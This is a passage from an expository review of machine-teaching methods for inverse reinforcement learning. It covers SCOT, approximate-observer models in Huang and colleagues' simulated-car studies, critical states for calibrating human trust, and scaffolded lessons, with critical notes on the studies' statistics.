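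They tested it on four navigation tasks. In one, the learner had to discover that one kind of terrain carried a larger penalty than another. The program chose a starting point from which the long route over low-penalty terrain was only slightly better than the short route over high-penalty terrain. In tasks with two destinations, it started near the point where the teacher would switch from one to the other. A and B also involve nearly equal options, since the robot's penalty of 3 is just above the penalty for a two-action detour and just below that for a four-action one. Learners given optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on the terrain tasks, and about 8 times as many on the others.

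Cakmak and Lopes also tested whether people choose such examples when they teach a machine. Eighty people recruited online each taught a simulated robot one of the four tasks. They chose only the starting square of each demonstration, and the software drew the optimal route from there. Among the 40 people who were asked just to pick informative paths, 5 chose an optimal set. The other 40 were also told that a path is more informative when the alternatives are good options too, and 17 of them chose an optimal set. This second group's choices left less uncertainty on average in every task, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. A common mistake was to assume that the longest path would teach the most. People do adapt their behaviour when they try to show a task, but few seem to find the best demonstrations without help.

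The remaining volume is a poor guide to when the teacher has given enough demonstrations. The teacher has to choose a volume threshold for stopping, and no single threshold suits every task. If the threshold is too high, the learner may still make serious mistakes, and if it is too low, the program never stops. Random sampling also estimates volume badly when there are many weights.

A more basic failure occurs when two actions tie. Suppose the floor also has gravel, whose weight is unknown, and the delivery robot meets two patches of mud in a row that it could avoid with six extra actions. Crossing both patches carries a penalty of 2 × 3 = 6, the same as the six extra actions, so both routes are optimal. If the robot demonstrates both, the observer learns that w_mud is exactly 3w_action. With three weights to learn, the remaining candidates lie on a plane, which has no volume. The program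 therefore calculates that no uncertainty remains, although the observer knows nothing about gravel. Worse, as Brown and Niekum point out, the program preferentially selects such ties, because no other demonstration removes as much volume.

### Covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum's solution is to stop measuring volume and cover the constraints directly. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts from the true weights and works as follows:

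1. Compute the optimal policy and the expected feature counts that follow each action in each state.
2. Write down the half-space constraints that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. For each constraint, a linear program checks whether the others already imply it.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from every possible starting state, and record which constraints each one conveys.
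5. Pick the demonstration that conveys the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

For the delivery robot, step 3 removes the constraint from C. Step 5 then picks A and B in either order and stops. The algorithm needs no threshold, and it doesn't have to run an IRL learner on each possible set of demonstrations. It also handles ties, because a tie adds two constraints to the list and the constraints about gravel still have to be covered.

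Brown and Niekum state that a learner with any weights in the equivalence class will have zero regret, unless those weights give every state the same reward. This is true inside the class but can fail at its boundary, where actions can tie. A learner that chose exactly c = 2 would be indifferent between crossing the mud and taking a two-action detour, and might cross, losing one point under the true objective. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem for an imitation learner by treating each demonstrated action as strictly better than the alternatives.

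Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids, each with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state and the action taken there. They ran the volume method until it found no demonstration that reduced the volume further. They then gave each set of demonstrations to an IRL program and measured how well the program acted.

| Method | State-action pairs | Regret | States with a wrong action | Time to choose |
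|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random optimal actions | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 seconds |

The volume method chose fewer examples because it stopped too early, even though it ran for nearly three hours. SCOT beat random selection by a smaller margin. About the same number of random pairs brought regret down to 0.015, so most of SCOT's gain in reward over the volume method came from showing enough examples. Careful selection mattered more for getting the action right in every state, since the learner chose a wrong action in 10% of states after random examples and in under 1% after SCOT's. Removing redundant constraints cut the lesson to about a quarter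 of its length.

SCOT can also serve as a benchmark for learners that ask their own questions. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum compared its demonstrations with several published strategies for choosing which state to ask about. Asking about the state where the learner is least sure what to do ended up no better than asking at random, while asking about the state where a mistake could be most serious came close to SCOT. Brown and Niekum call this benchmark a lower bound on the number of questions a learner needs, but it is only an estimate of one, because SCOT doesn't always find the smallest set.

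### How far from the smallest set

Step 5 is greedy, meaning it picks the best next demonstration without looking further ahead. Suppose there are six constraints. One demonstration covers constraints 1, 2 and 3, another covers 4, 5 and 6, and a third covers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy rule picks the third demonstration first because it covers the most constraints. Covering 3 and 6 then requires both of the others, so the rule uses all three demonstrations when the first two would have been enough.

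SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily, and after any number of choices it has covered at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the most constraints that the same number of demonstrations could have covered. Brown and Niekum describe this as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but the theorem bounds coverage. A factor below 1 can't bound the number of demonstrations, because no method can use fewer than the minimum. The theorem relies on diminishing returns, which hold here because a demonstration never covers more new constraints later in the lesson than it would have earlier. Cakmak and Lopes apply the same theorem to the volume of candidate weights eliminated. If the best five demonstrations would eliminate 90% of that volume, five greedy ones eliminate at least 57%.

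The bound on the number of demonstrations is logarithmic. Suppose the smallest sufficient set has k demonstrations and there are m constraints. Those k demonstrations between them cover everything still uncovered, so at least one must cover a k-th of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After t choices, the number of uncovered constraints is therefore at most

m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ < m·exp(−t/k).

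Once t reaches k·ln m, the right-hand side is no more than 1, so no constraint can remain. If five demonstrations could cover 20 constraints, the greedy method might use up to 15. Goldman and Kearns cite a logarithmic bound of this kind for set cover in general.

Bharti and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of demonstrated states is NP-hard for a simpler learner, which copies the teacher's choices by scoring actions directly and never infers a reward. Each demonstrated state gives this learner a set of half-space constraints. Their greedy method uses more demonstrations than necessary by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of alternative actions, because a state can't cover more constraints than it has alternative actions. The proof doesn't automatically extend to IRL learners, but their covering problem has the same form.

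Some objectives can be taught with very few demonstrations, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, a player facing six slots must take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, and two are enough to teach the rule. On one, the player takes a diamond in the first slot over one in the sixth slot that has one edge fewer, so one edge must be worth more than five slots. On the other, the player takes the rightmost of the tied diamonds, so being further right must be worth something. Like A and B, the two boards limit the trade-off from opposite sides.

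### Adapting to the learner

SCOT fixes the whole lesson in advance. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher choose each demonstration after checking what the learner would currently do. Their learner doesn't rule candidates out. It holds a single set of weights w and adjusts it after each demonstration:

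w ← w − η(μ_learner − μ_demonstration),

where η is the learning rate, and the two μ terms are the feature counts that the learner's own policy would produce and those in the demonstration. If the learner would have crossed more mud than the teacher did, its weight on mud goes down.

An omniscient teacher knows the learner's current weights and learning rate, so it can compute where each demonstration would move the weights and choose the one that brings them closest to the target. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable regret. Cutting the regret from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about as many extra demonstrations as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001. The proof assumes that the available demonstrations can always move the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner's reward function can represent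 something close to the true objective.

They also designed a teacher that doesn't know how the learner updates. After every five demonstrations, it tests the learner by watching it act from each starting point. It then demonstrates the situation in which the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's. In a simple driving simulator, the learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, so the teacher concentrated on lanes with grass, pedestrians or a carpool restriction. The learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations, and this teacher did nearly as well as the omniscient one.

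The teacher did badly when the learner couldn't represent the objective. In another version, driving in the carpool lane earned a reward unless police were present, a rule that the learner's weighted sum of features could not express. The learner made no progress on that lane, so the gap there stayed the largest and the teacher kept demonstrating it. The learner ended up worse overall than with random teaching. When Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a more flexible reward function, the problem disappeared. A teacher that always works on the largest error therefore needs some way to recognise when the learner can't learn what it is demonstrating.

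### One lesson for several learners

A robot often has more than one observer, and teaching them all together would save effort. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, studied when this is possible for simulated learners that infer an objective and then act on it. They showed that if the same objective leads two learners to different optimal policies, in general no single set of demonstrations can teach it to both.

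For example, suppose a learner can take a small reward now or try for one twice as large that is one step further away. The first step towards the larger reward always succeeds for one learner but often fails for another, which then has to try again. With γ = 0.9, the second learner should take the small reward if its chance of success on each try is below about 11%. Whichever choice the teacher demonstrates, one of the learners infers the wrong objective. Leaving the choice out doesn't help, because then neither learner has a reason to prefer the right action. In simpler teaching problems such as classification, learners with different starting beliefs can still share a lesson if it contains enough examples. A demonstration is less direct evidence, because what it implies about the objective depends on what the learner believes the actions will do.

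Melo and Lopes propose two methods to address this. SplitTeach computes a set of demonstrations for each learner with Brown and Niekum's method, shows the shared demonstrations to all learners and teaches the rest individually. JointTeach looks for the single set that causes the smallest total loss. They tested both on several simulated tasks, including a toothbrushing task in which one learner couldn't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. Effort in the table is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs divided by the number of states.

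| Method | Brushing: effort | Brushing: value lost | Random tasks: effort | Random tasks: value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lesson for each learner | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| SplitTeach | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| JointTeach | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| One learner's lesson for both | 0.3 | 3.9 or 17.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 or 4.4 |

The two values in the last row depend on which learner the lesson was designed for. SplitTeach saved effort without any loss on these tasks, but on another small task the learners had so little in common that it saved nothing.

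People who only want to predict a robot have a somewhat easier task than these learners. A passenger doesn't need to be able to drive like the car, so differences in driving skill needn't matter. But passengers with different beliefs about what the car can do would still infer different objectives from the same manoeuvre.

### What the teacher has to know

All of these methods depend on knowing a good deal about the learner. SCOT's guarantee covers Bayesian IRL only in the limit of zero temperature, where the learner treats every demonstration as perfectly optimal. Melo and Lopes object that the usual half-space constraints require the learner to know how the teacher would behave after each action, including in states it has never seen. Their own algorithms avoid this requirement, but the teacher must have an exact model of every learner, which they admit may be unrealistic. Kamalaruban and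 colleagues' second teacher needs the least information because it works from test results, but its learners in the experiments were still programs with a fixed update rule. Brown and Niekum also built a learner that expects its examples to be informative, and Lee and colleagues later adapted this kind of teaching for people.

Demonstrating close calls makes a lesson shorter, but also more likely to fail when a human observer misjudges how long an alternative would take. Demonstrations A and B work only if the observer correctly judges that one detour would take two extra actions and the other four. An observer who thought the detour in B would have taken only two would conclude that c is at most 2. Having already ruled out c = 1 from A, they would have no candidate left.

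## Observers who infer only approximately

A single misjudged detour can lead an exact observer to reject the true objective, so Huang and colleagues planned demonstrations for observers who infer only approximately. They wanted to know which kind of approximate inference describes people well enough for a simulated car to choose good demonstrations for them. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) describes this work in more detail and adds tests of what happens when the car's model of the person is wrong.

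People can't infer an agent's objective exactly, for two reasons. First, a robot that learns from a person guiding its arm by hand gets an exact record of the movement, but a passenger in a car has only a rough idea of where the car is and how fast it is going. Second, even a passenger who saw the path perfectly couldn't always tell whether it was the best one for a given objective or very slightly worse. Suppose two cars with slightly different objectives would leave gaps of 20 and 21 metres behind the same lorry. An exact observer can use that difference to reject one of the objectives, but a passenger won't notice it.

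### Half convinced by the mud

After demonstrations A and B, an exact observer is certain that the robot's penalty for mud is c = 3. The Boltzmann observer from earlier, at a temperature of 1, multiplies the probability of the detour in A by the probability of the crossing in B:

| | c = 1 | c = 3 (true) | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, a two-action detour | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Probability of B, crossing to save four actions | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
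| Product | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Boltzmann observer after A and B | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Exact observer after A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A detour favours the larger penalties and a crossing favours the smaller ones, so B cancels the overshoot that A caused. The observer now considers the true value the most probable, but gives it a probability only just over one half.

Repeating the demonstrations helps this observer, although an exact observer would learn nothing more from the repeats. Each further showing of A and B roughly doubles the odds of c = 3 against either alternative. After four showings of each, the probability of c = 3 passes 0.9.

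The robot could also choose demonstrations in which the routes differ more. Suppose it meets two patches of mud in a row, takes a four-action detour around them in one demonstration, and drives through both to save eight actions in another. Every penalty has doubled, so an exact observer draws the same conclusions as before. The Boltzmann observer now assigns the true value a probability of 0.77, because the gap between the better and worse routes is twice as large. Whether this works on people depends on how they compare routes. If they judge the gap in proportion to the totals, a choice between penalties of 4 and 6 is no easier for them to interpret than one between 2 and 3.

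### What counts as close enough

Huang and colleagues' observer considers many candidate sets of weights. For each candidate w, the observer works out the path x_w that a car with those weights would have taken and compares it with the path x that the car did take. After n demonstrations,

P(w | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(x₁ | w) × … × P(xₙ | w).

The models differ in P(x | w), the probability that the observer assigns to a path under a candidate. An observer who eliminates candidates uses

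P(x | w) ∝ 1 if d(x_w, x) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where d is a distance between the two paths and τ is the tolerance. An observer who only marks candidates down uses

P(x | w) ∝ exp(−d(x_w, x)/λ),

where λ is a temperature, as before. A higher τ or λ means a more lenient observer. Huang and colleagues combined each of these rules with three distances:

| Distance | Formula for d(x_w, x) | The paths are close if |
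|---|---|---|
| Reward | w·μ(x_w) − w·μ(x) | the observed path scores nearly as well under w as the best one |
| Space | average of ‖x_w(t) − x(t)‖ over time | the car is in nearly the same place at each moment |
| Strategy | 0 if the strategy is the same, otherwise infinite | the car makes the same general manoeuvre |

Here μ(x) is the total of each feature along a path, and x(t) is the car's position at time t. The reward distance is the regret of the observed path under the candidate's weights. Exact inference eliminates candidates by reward distance with a tolerance of zero.

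The six combinations in the table give five distinct models, because a distance that is either zero or infinite gives the same result whether the observer eliminates candidates or lowers their probability.

Two trajectories can be close by one distance and far apart by another. A robot that passes a patch of mud on the left earns the same reward as one that passes it on the right, though their paths are far apart. A car that merges just behind another car uses the same strategy as one that stays well back, but a passenger would form very different impressions of the two.

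Another weakness of the reward distance is that doubling every weight in an objective doubles the distance, even though the objective still produces the same behaviour. Unless the candidates share a common scale, an observer with a fixed tolerance will treat two objectives differently even when they produce identical behaviour. Distance in space avoids this problem.

### The maximum-entropy case

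Marking candidates down by reward distance is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi routes. With a temperature added, their rule is

P(x | w) = exp(w·μ(x)/λ) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·μ(x′)/λ) over every path x′ that the car could have taken. Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(w·μ(x_w)/λ) turns the numerator into

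exp(−(w·μ(x_w) − w·μ(x))/λ),

which is the rule for marking down by reward distance. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the two models as equivalent.

They are equivalent only if the observer keeps the denominator, Z. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating Z as the main computational challenge in large or continuous problems, which is why someone might leave it out. Huang and colleagues left the denominator out, and Huang reports that including it gave very similar results for the car.

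Leaving out the denominator makes more difference to the delivery robot. After demonstration A, the three penalties have probabilities of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42 without the denominator, and 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49 with it. The overshoot disappears because every candidate for which the detour is optimal gets the maximum score, however strongly it favours the detour. After A and B, the probabilities without the denominator are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. A teacher that leaves out the denominator will therefore miss the risk that a demonstration makes its preferences look stronger than they are.

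### Choosing the lesson

Given a model of the observer, the algorithm chooses situations to show as follows:

1. Compute the car's optimal path in every available situation.
2. For each situation, calculate the probability that the observer would assign to the true weights after seeing that path, in addition to everything shown so far.
3. Add the situation that gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat until there are ten examples or no further example raises the probability.

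The denominator in Bayes' theorem requires summing over every possible set of weights, so Huang and colleagues used 1,000 randomly drawn candidates instead, all equally likely at the start. They computed the optimal paths and the distances between them in advance, and choosing each lesson then took less than a minute.

When the observer eliminates candidates, the 63% bound on greedy selection applies to the number of wrong candidates eliminated, so a lesson can meet the bound and still leave the observer unsure of the true candidate. Suppose the best lesson would eliminate all 999 wrong candidates. The theorem guarantees that the greedy lesson eliminates at least 632. If it eliminated only that many, 367 wrong candidates would remain, and the observer would give the true one a probability of 1 in 368.

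The car also needs a value for the tolerance or temperature. If the tolerance is too large, almost nothing the car does will rule anything out, and if it is too small, one or two examples will seem to settle everything. The change can be abrupt, as in the mud example. The detour in A is worse than the best route by one action under c = 1, and so is the crossing in B under c = 5. An observer who eliminates candidates by reward distance will identify c = 3 from A and B with a tolerance of 0.5, but will learn nothing from them with a tolerance of 1.

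Huang and colleagues set each model's tolerance by assuming that people can be taught but need several examples. They tried the powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the values for which the probability of the true weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. Among these, they chose the value that produced the largest number of distinct examples. They didn't fit the tolerance to data from people, so the user study tested each distance together with a tolerance that might not have suited it. A poor result for a model could therefore have come from the distance or the tolerance.

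### The simulated car

The car travelled in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway with one other car nearby, and its goal was either to merge into the right lane or to drive straight on. By varying the goal and the other car's position and speed, Huang and colleagues created 21,216 situations:

| Class | Situations | Two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: the other car is in the right lane, which this car has to enter | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
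| Braking: the other car is ahead in the same lane | 1,768 | Stay behind, or change lanes to pass |
| Tailgating: the other car is behind in the same lane | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other: the cars don't affect each other | 14,144 | Merge right, or drive straight on |

The objective's five features were closeness to the other car (true weight −64), acceleration (−0.1), departure from the starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1), and distance from the goal (−0.5). The weight on closeness is less extreme than it looks, because Huang and colleagues rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness on its own scale. They describe the resulting driver as not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

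For an exact observer, the algorithm chose a single example. That example ruled out every wrong candidate objective, because each would have produced a path at least slightly different from the car's in that situation. For approximate observers, the algorithm chose more examples, up to eight.

Before recruiting people, Huang and colleagues tested all the lessons on simulated observers. Every lesson taught the exact observer perfectly, even one made of random situations, but the random lesson taught the approximate observers very little. The two lessons planned with distance in space worked fairly well even on observers that measured distance differently, which makes them a sensible choice for a teacher that doesn't know how its observer compares paths.

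### What people learned from the car

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched one of six lessons, planned either for an exact observer or for one of the five approximate ones. At the end, the researchers asked what the car's two possible goals had been and excluded the 30 who answered wrongly, leaving 161.

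People can't easily write down a set of weights or drive the way they think someone else would, so participants only had to recognise the car's driving. In each of six new situations, they saw four possible paths, two for each strategy, and picked the one that best matched the car's style. The six situations covered both strategies in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each path matched. Their score was their confidence in the path they picked, made negative if that path was wrong. Someone who guessed at random with a confidence of 4 would average −2, since three guesses in four would be wrong.

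The best lesson was planned for an observer who eliminates candidates by distance in space. People who saw it scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact lesson (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this lesson as the best of five after seeing the scores, and luck usually explains part of the top group's result. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives 0.125. Most of the other approximate lessons did little better than the exact one. The study is therefore some evidence that a well-chosen approximate model helps, but little evidence that any approximation will do.

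Across the approximate models, distance in space did best and distance in reward did worst, but the overall effect of the choice of distance was marginal (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep considering a candidate objective if its path would have looked similar to the observed one, whatever reward the observed path would have earned. Distance in space may also do better than distance in strategy because people notice differences within the same manoeuvre, such as how close the car gets to its neighbour.

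It made no significant difference whether the model eliminated candidates or lowered their probabilities. Elimination did very slightly better, perhaps because tracking which candidates remain possible is easier than maintaining a probability distribution over all of them.

The number of examples in a lesson had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), which makes it less likely that the approximate lesson did better simply because it was longer. Length could still have mattered, because lessons of different lengths also used different selections of situations. A direct test would compare the one-example lesson with the same lesson plus some uninformative driving.

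### Compared with ordinary driving

Passengers could also learn by watching the car handle whatever situations come up, so Huang and colleagues ran a follow-up in which it drove optimally in eight random situations. They recruited 33 people and kept 28 of them in the analysis. The best approximate lesson had a higher average score than the random situations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact lesson appeared to do worse than the random situations.

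This group saw eight examples, and no other group saw more. But two-thirds of the available situations belonged to the "other" class, so a random set of eight would include, on average, fewer than three that gave any information about how the car behaves around its neighbours.

All 28 people saw the same eight situations, so the comparison is with one particular random sequence. Huang and colleagues tried to choose a typical one by generating 1,000 random sequences, ranking them by how well they would teach an exact observer, and taking the middle one. The random sequence in their simulations taught the exact observer perfectly. If they showed people that same sequence, at least half of the 1,000 tied for first place, and the ranking can't have distinguished much between them.

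### Seeing only one side

Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the scores and found that people did well on a test situation if the lesson had included the strategy that situation called for. They did worse if they had seen only the opposite strategy than if they had seen neither. People who had seen the car merge only behind other cars tended to expect it always to do so.

The researchers turned this into a count of "helpful" examples. The count for a strategy is the number of times it appears in the lesson. If it never appears, the count is minus the number of times the opposite strategy appears. A lesson with two merges behind and none in front therefore scores 2 for merging behind and −2 for merging in front.

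This count correlated strongly with performance (r = 0.83). It would probably predict new results less well, because the researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in the same scores. Each data point is also a group's average on one test situation, which hides differences between individuals.

Coverage means showing at least one example of each strategy. To add it to the algorithm, Huang and colleagues maximised

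P(w\* | x₁, …, xₙ) + ν × (number of strategies shown at least once),

where w\* stands for the true weights. The algorithm keeps ν at 0 while new examples still noticeably raise the observer's probability for w\*. It then sets ν to 1 and adds an example of each missing strategy, again choosing the situations that the model rates as most informative.

They tested two new lessons on another 63 people, of whom they kept 53. One added coverage to the best approximate lesson. The other picked a random situation for each of the eight strategies. They compared both with the random lesson without coverage:

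| Lesson | Compared with random driving |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model, no coverage | p = 0.23 |
| Random situations, with coverage | p = 0.159 |
| Best approximate model, with coverage | p = 0.049 |

The lesson that combined the approximate model with coverage also had the highest average score of the four. Its participants were new, so luck in the first study can't have inflated their scores. But the p-value of 0.049 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result would not be significant after a correction for three comparisons, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

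The results also don't show that the approximate model helped. The researchers conclude that it must have contributed something, because coverage with random situations did not significantly beat random driving. But one coverage lesson's p-value was just below the significance threshold and the other's was somewhat above it, so the two lessons could be equally good. Showing that the model helped would require comparing them directly, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

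The main test of coverage also contains an error. Huang and colleagues report F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07 and call the effect marginal, but that F value gives a p-value of about 0.18. The 1.82 may be the t statistic, the square root of F, which would give p = 0.07. Huang repeats the figures in the dissertation. Neither p-value is significant, so the case for coverage depends on the borderline comparison with random driving and on the correlation that inspired it.

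*Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, proposed combining a model of noisy inference with coverage before this study did. It seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

### Whether inference explains the need for coverage

Huang and colleagues take the need for coverage as a sign that IRL alone doesn't capture how people extrapolate from what they see. But part of the pattern would occur even in an observer that infers exactly. Suppose an observer has seen no demonstrations and must predict whether the delivery robot will drive through mud that it could avoid with a four-action detour. Two of the three candidates, c = 1 and c = 3, imply that it will, so the observer gives this correct prediction a probability of two-thirds. Demonstration A rules out c = 1, and the probability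 falls to one half. Seeing one kind of behaviour has made the observer worse at predicting the other kind, even though its inference is exact.

The stronger evidence against the models is that an extra example of a missing strategy helped people learn, even though the algorithm had stopped adding examples because its model of the observer predicted that no more would help. People may have been considering objectives outside the candidate set, attending to other features, or partly copying the behaviour they had seen instead of inferring an objective. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Huang and colleagues cautiously concluded that their candidate models don't fully describe how people extrapolate, and they proposed another that combines approximate inference with memory of similar examples. Its predictions correlated with participants' ratings at between 0.40 and 0.61, compared with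 0.34 to 0.40 for approximate inference alone.

Every participant saw a car with the same objective weights, which limits all of these results because the scores depend partly on how closely that car's driving resembled what people already expected. Teaching one group the objective of a very timid driver and another group that of a very aggressive one would show whether the method can move people's expectations in either direction.

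### When the car misjudges its passenger

Huang used simulated observers to test the effect of a wrong observer model in the car's planner. In one set of tests, the observers were twice or half as lenient as the planner assumed. The more lenient observers learned almost nothing from any lesson. The stricter ones did well with most of the lessons planned for approximate observers, but still couldn't learn from random driving or from the single example chosen for an exact observer.

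A teacher that is unsure how strict its observer is should therefore assume a fairly lenient one. If the observer turns out to be stricter, the teacher will mostly just have given some unnecessary examples. A lesson planned for too strict an observer may teach nothing, and the exact lesson is planned for the strictest observer possible.

Huang also tested observers who overlooked a feature. The car's objective penalised hard braking, for instance, but a passenger might pay no attention to how suddenly the car slowed down. Such a passenger can't learn the full objective, so Huang counted them as successful if they learned the right trade-offs among the remaining features. Teaching still became much less effective:

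| Feature the observer ignores | Lesson situations where the best path changes | Lesson situations where the best strategy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 50% | 21% |
| Turning | 50% | 14% |

In half of the chosen situations, the car's path wasn't optimal under any objective that was correct about the features the passenger noticed. An exact observer therefore rejects all the correct candidates, so almost no lesson could teach it. The approximate observers also did badly, although the lesson planned around elimination by distance in space did slightly better than the rest.

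That lesson was also the best one for people, and for simulated observers who ignored acceleration. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too. They watched the car from above on a screen, where braking is much harder to notice than from inside the car. The similarity between the two results is only suggestive, but a lesson that works in a video might need changing for people who can feel the car move.

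By contrast, observers who considered an extra feature that the car ignored learned as well as observers with the right features. However, Huang scored them leniently, accepting any weight on the extra feature. A passenger who correctly learned how the car trades speed against distance, but wrongly believed that it penalized turning, would have counted as a success, even though that passenger could make bad predictions on a winding road.

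All these tests assume that the car is optimal for some objective. Huang notes that this rules out many robots trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, because their behaviour need not be optimal under any single set of weights.

### Showing where the choice matters

A year after the first study, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tried a method that doesn't require an optimal robot. A program again taught human observers, but this time about its own competence, so that they could judge whether to use a robot and when to take over from it.

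A flexible neural network can behave in almost any way in situations that a person hasn't seen, so no short list of examples can pin down its whole policy. The researchers' answer was to show only critical states, meaning situations where it matters a great deal which action the robot takes. On an empty motorway, a car can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without any harm. If the car in front brakes hard, almost every action except slowing down is a bad one. By one of their definitions, a state s is critical if

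max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the average run over all available actions and t is a threshold. The values of Q come from the robot's own training. If a car has failed to learn that red lights matter, stopping at one won't appear among its critical states, and a person who notices the omission has learned something important about the car.

This criterion selects different situations from the ones that best teach an objective. An efficient lesson about weights uses choices between options of nearly equal value. In a critical state, by contrast, most alternatives would be much worse than the right action, so a person doesn't need fine judgement to identify it.

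The first of two studies used Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers built each set of critical states by hand to contain at most one kind of mistake, and divided 72 people among six groups. Five groups each saw a different set, and the sixth learned only that the program won 95% of its games. People trusted the program much less if they saw it take a wrong action in a critical state (p < 0.0001 on all three questions about trust). They did not trust it significantly less if the set omitted an important state or included an unimportant one.

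Almost half of the group that saw no mistakes still chose to take over when a difficult shot came up, even though they had seen the program handle both kinds of difficult shot correctly.

The second study used two real neural network policies for driving on a simulated motorway, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Each of sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states from each, or a one-minute drive by each. To choose the critical states, the researchers grouped the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded time steps into ten clusters of similar situations and showed one from each, which ensured variety, as coverage does.

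People then said how likely they would be to take control in a range of traffic situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001, corrected for multiple comparisons). Neither of the other groups made that distinction. This result has stronger statistical support than the earlier study's result for coverage. Answers to direct questions about trust also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

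Seeing the critical states helped people tell the two policies apart. It also made them less inclined to take over from either one, compared with people who had seen ordinary driving or random states. That may be an improvement for the better policy, but it is a concern for the worse one, which had not learned to handle at least two of the test situations.

The method has no model of how a person generalises from the ten examples, so the person has to generalise without its help. They need to know the task well enough to judge for themselves which situations are critical and notice which of those the robot has left out. The Pong players readily spotted a paddle moving the wrong way, but their trust fell little when a situation was missing.

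## Teaching in steps, with tests and feedback

The close calls that teach an objective most efficiently require more reasoning from an observer than critical states do. To learn from demonstration B that crossing mud is no worse for the robot than taking four actions, a person has to notice the route the robot didn't take, count its extra squares and compare them with one patch of mud. Someone who doesn't count the squares may conclude that mud makes no difference to the robot.

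Since 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have been trying to make such lessons easier to follow, in studies where a program teaches people a simulated robot's objective. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from SCOT, the greedy method that covers every constraint on an objective with few demonstrations. They expected people to struggle with a few demonstrations that each contained a lot of information, so they showed easier ones first, a kind of temporary support that educators call scaffolding.

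### Ordering examples by how much they rule out

To sort demonstrations from easy to hard, the program must measure how much each one reveals about the robot's objective. Only the proportions between the objective's weights affect the robot's behaviour, so an objective is effectively a direction. With three weights, the possible directions form the surface of a sphere. The objectives that fit a demonstration occupy a patch of that surface, and a smaller patch means a more informative demonstration.

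The delivery robot has only two weights, so its possible objectives lie on a circle. An observer who knows that each action lowers the reward starts with half the circle, or 180 degrees. Demonstration A, the two-action detour, leaves mud penalties of 2 or more, which span 27 degrees. Demonstration B leaves penalties of 4 or less, which span 166 degrees because they include every objective that gives mud no penalty or rewards it. By this measure, A is much more informative than B, which rules out only 14 degrees.

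The program builds a lesson as follows:

1. Find the SCOT demonstrations, which together reveal as much as possible.
2. Calculate the patch for every other possible demonstration (there are 25,600 in the delivery task) and sort them into six groups by size.
3. Take candidates from every other group, which gives examples with low, medium and high information.
4. Among these, prefer the scene that looks most like the previous one, and then the scene with the least clutter.
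5. Show the examples in order from the largest patch to the smallest.

Step 4 is meant to help people see why the robot changed its route. Ideally, the robot and the package stay where they were and one new patch of mud appears. Mud far from the route is clutter, since a person might think it influenced the robot.

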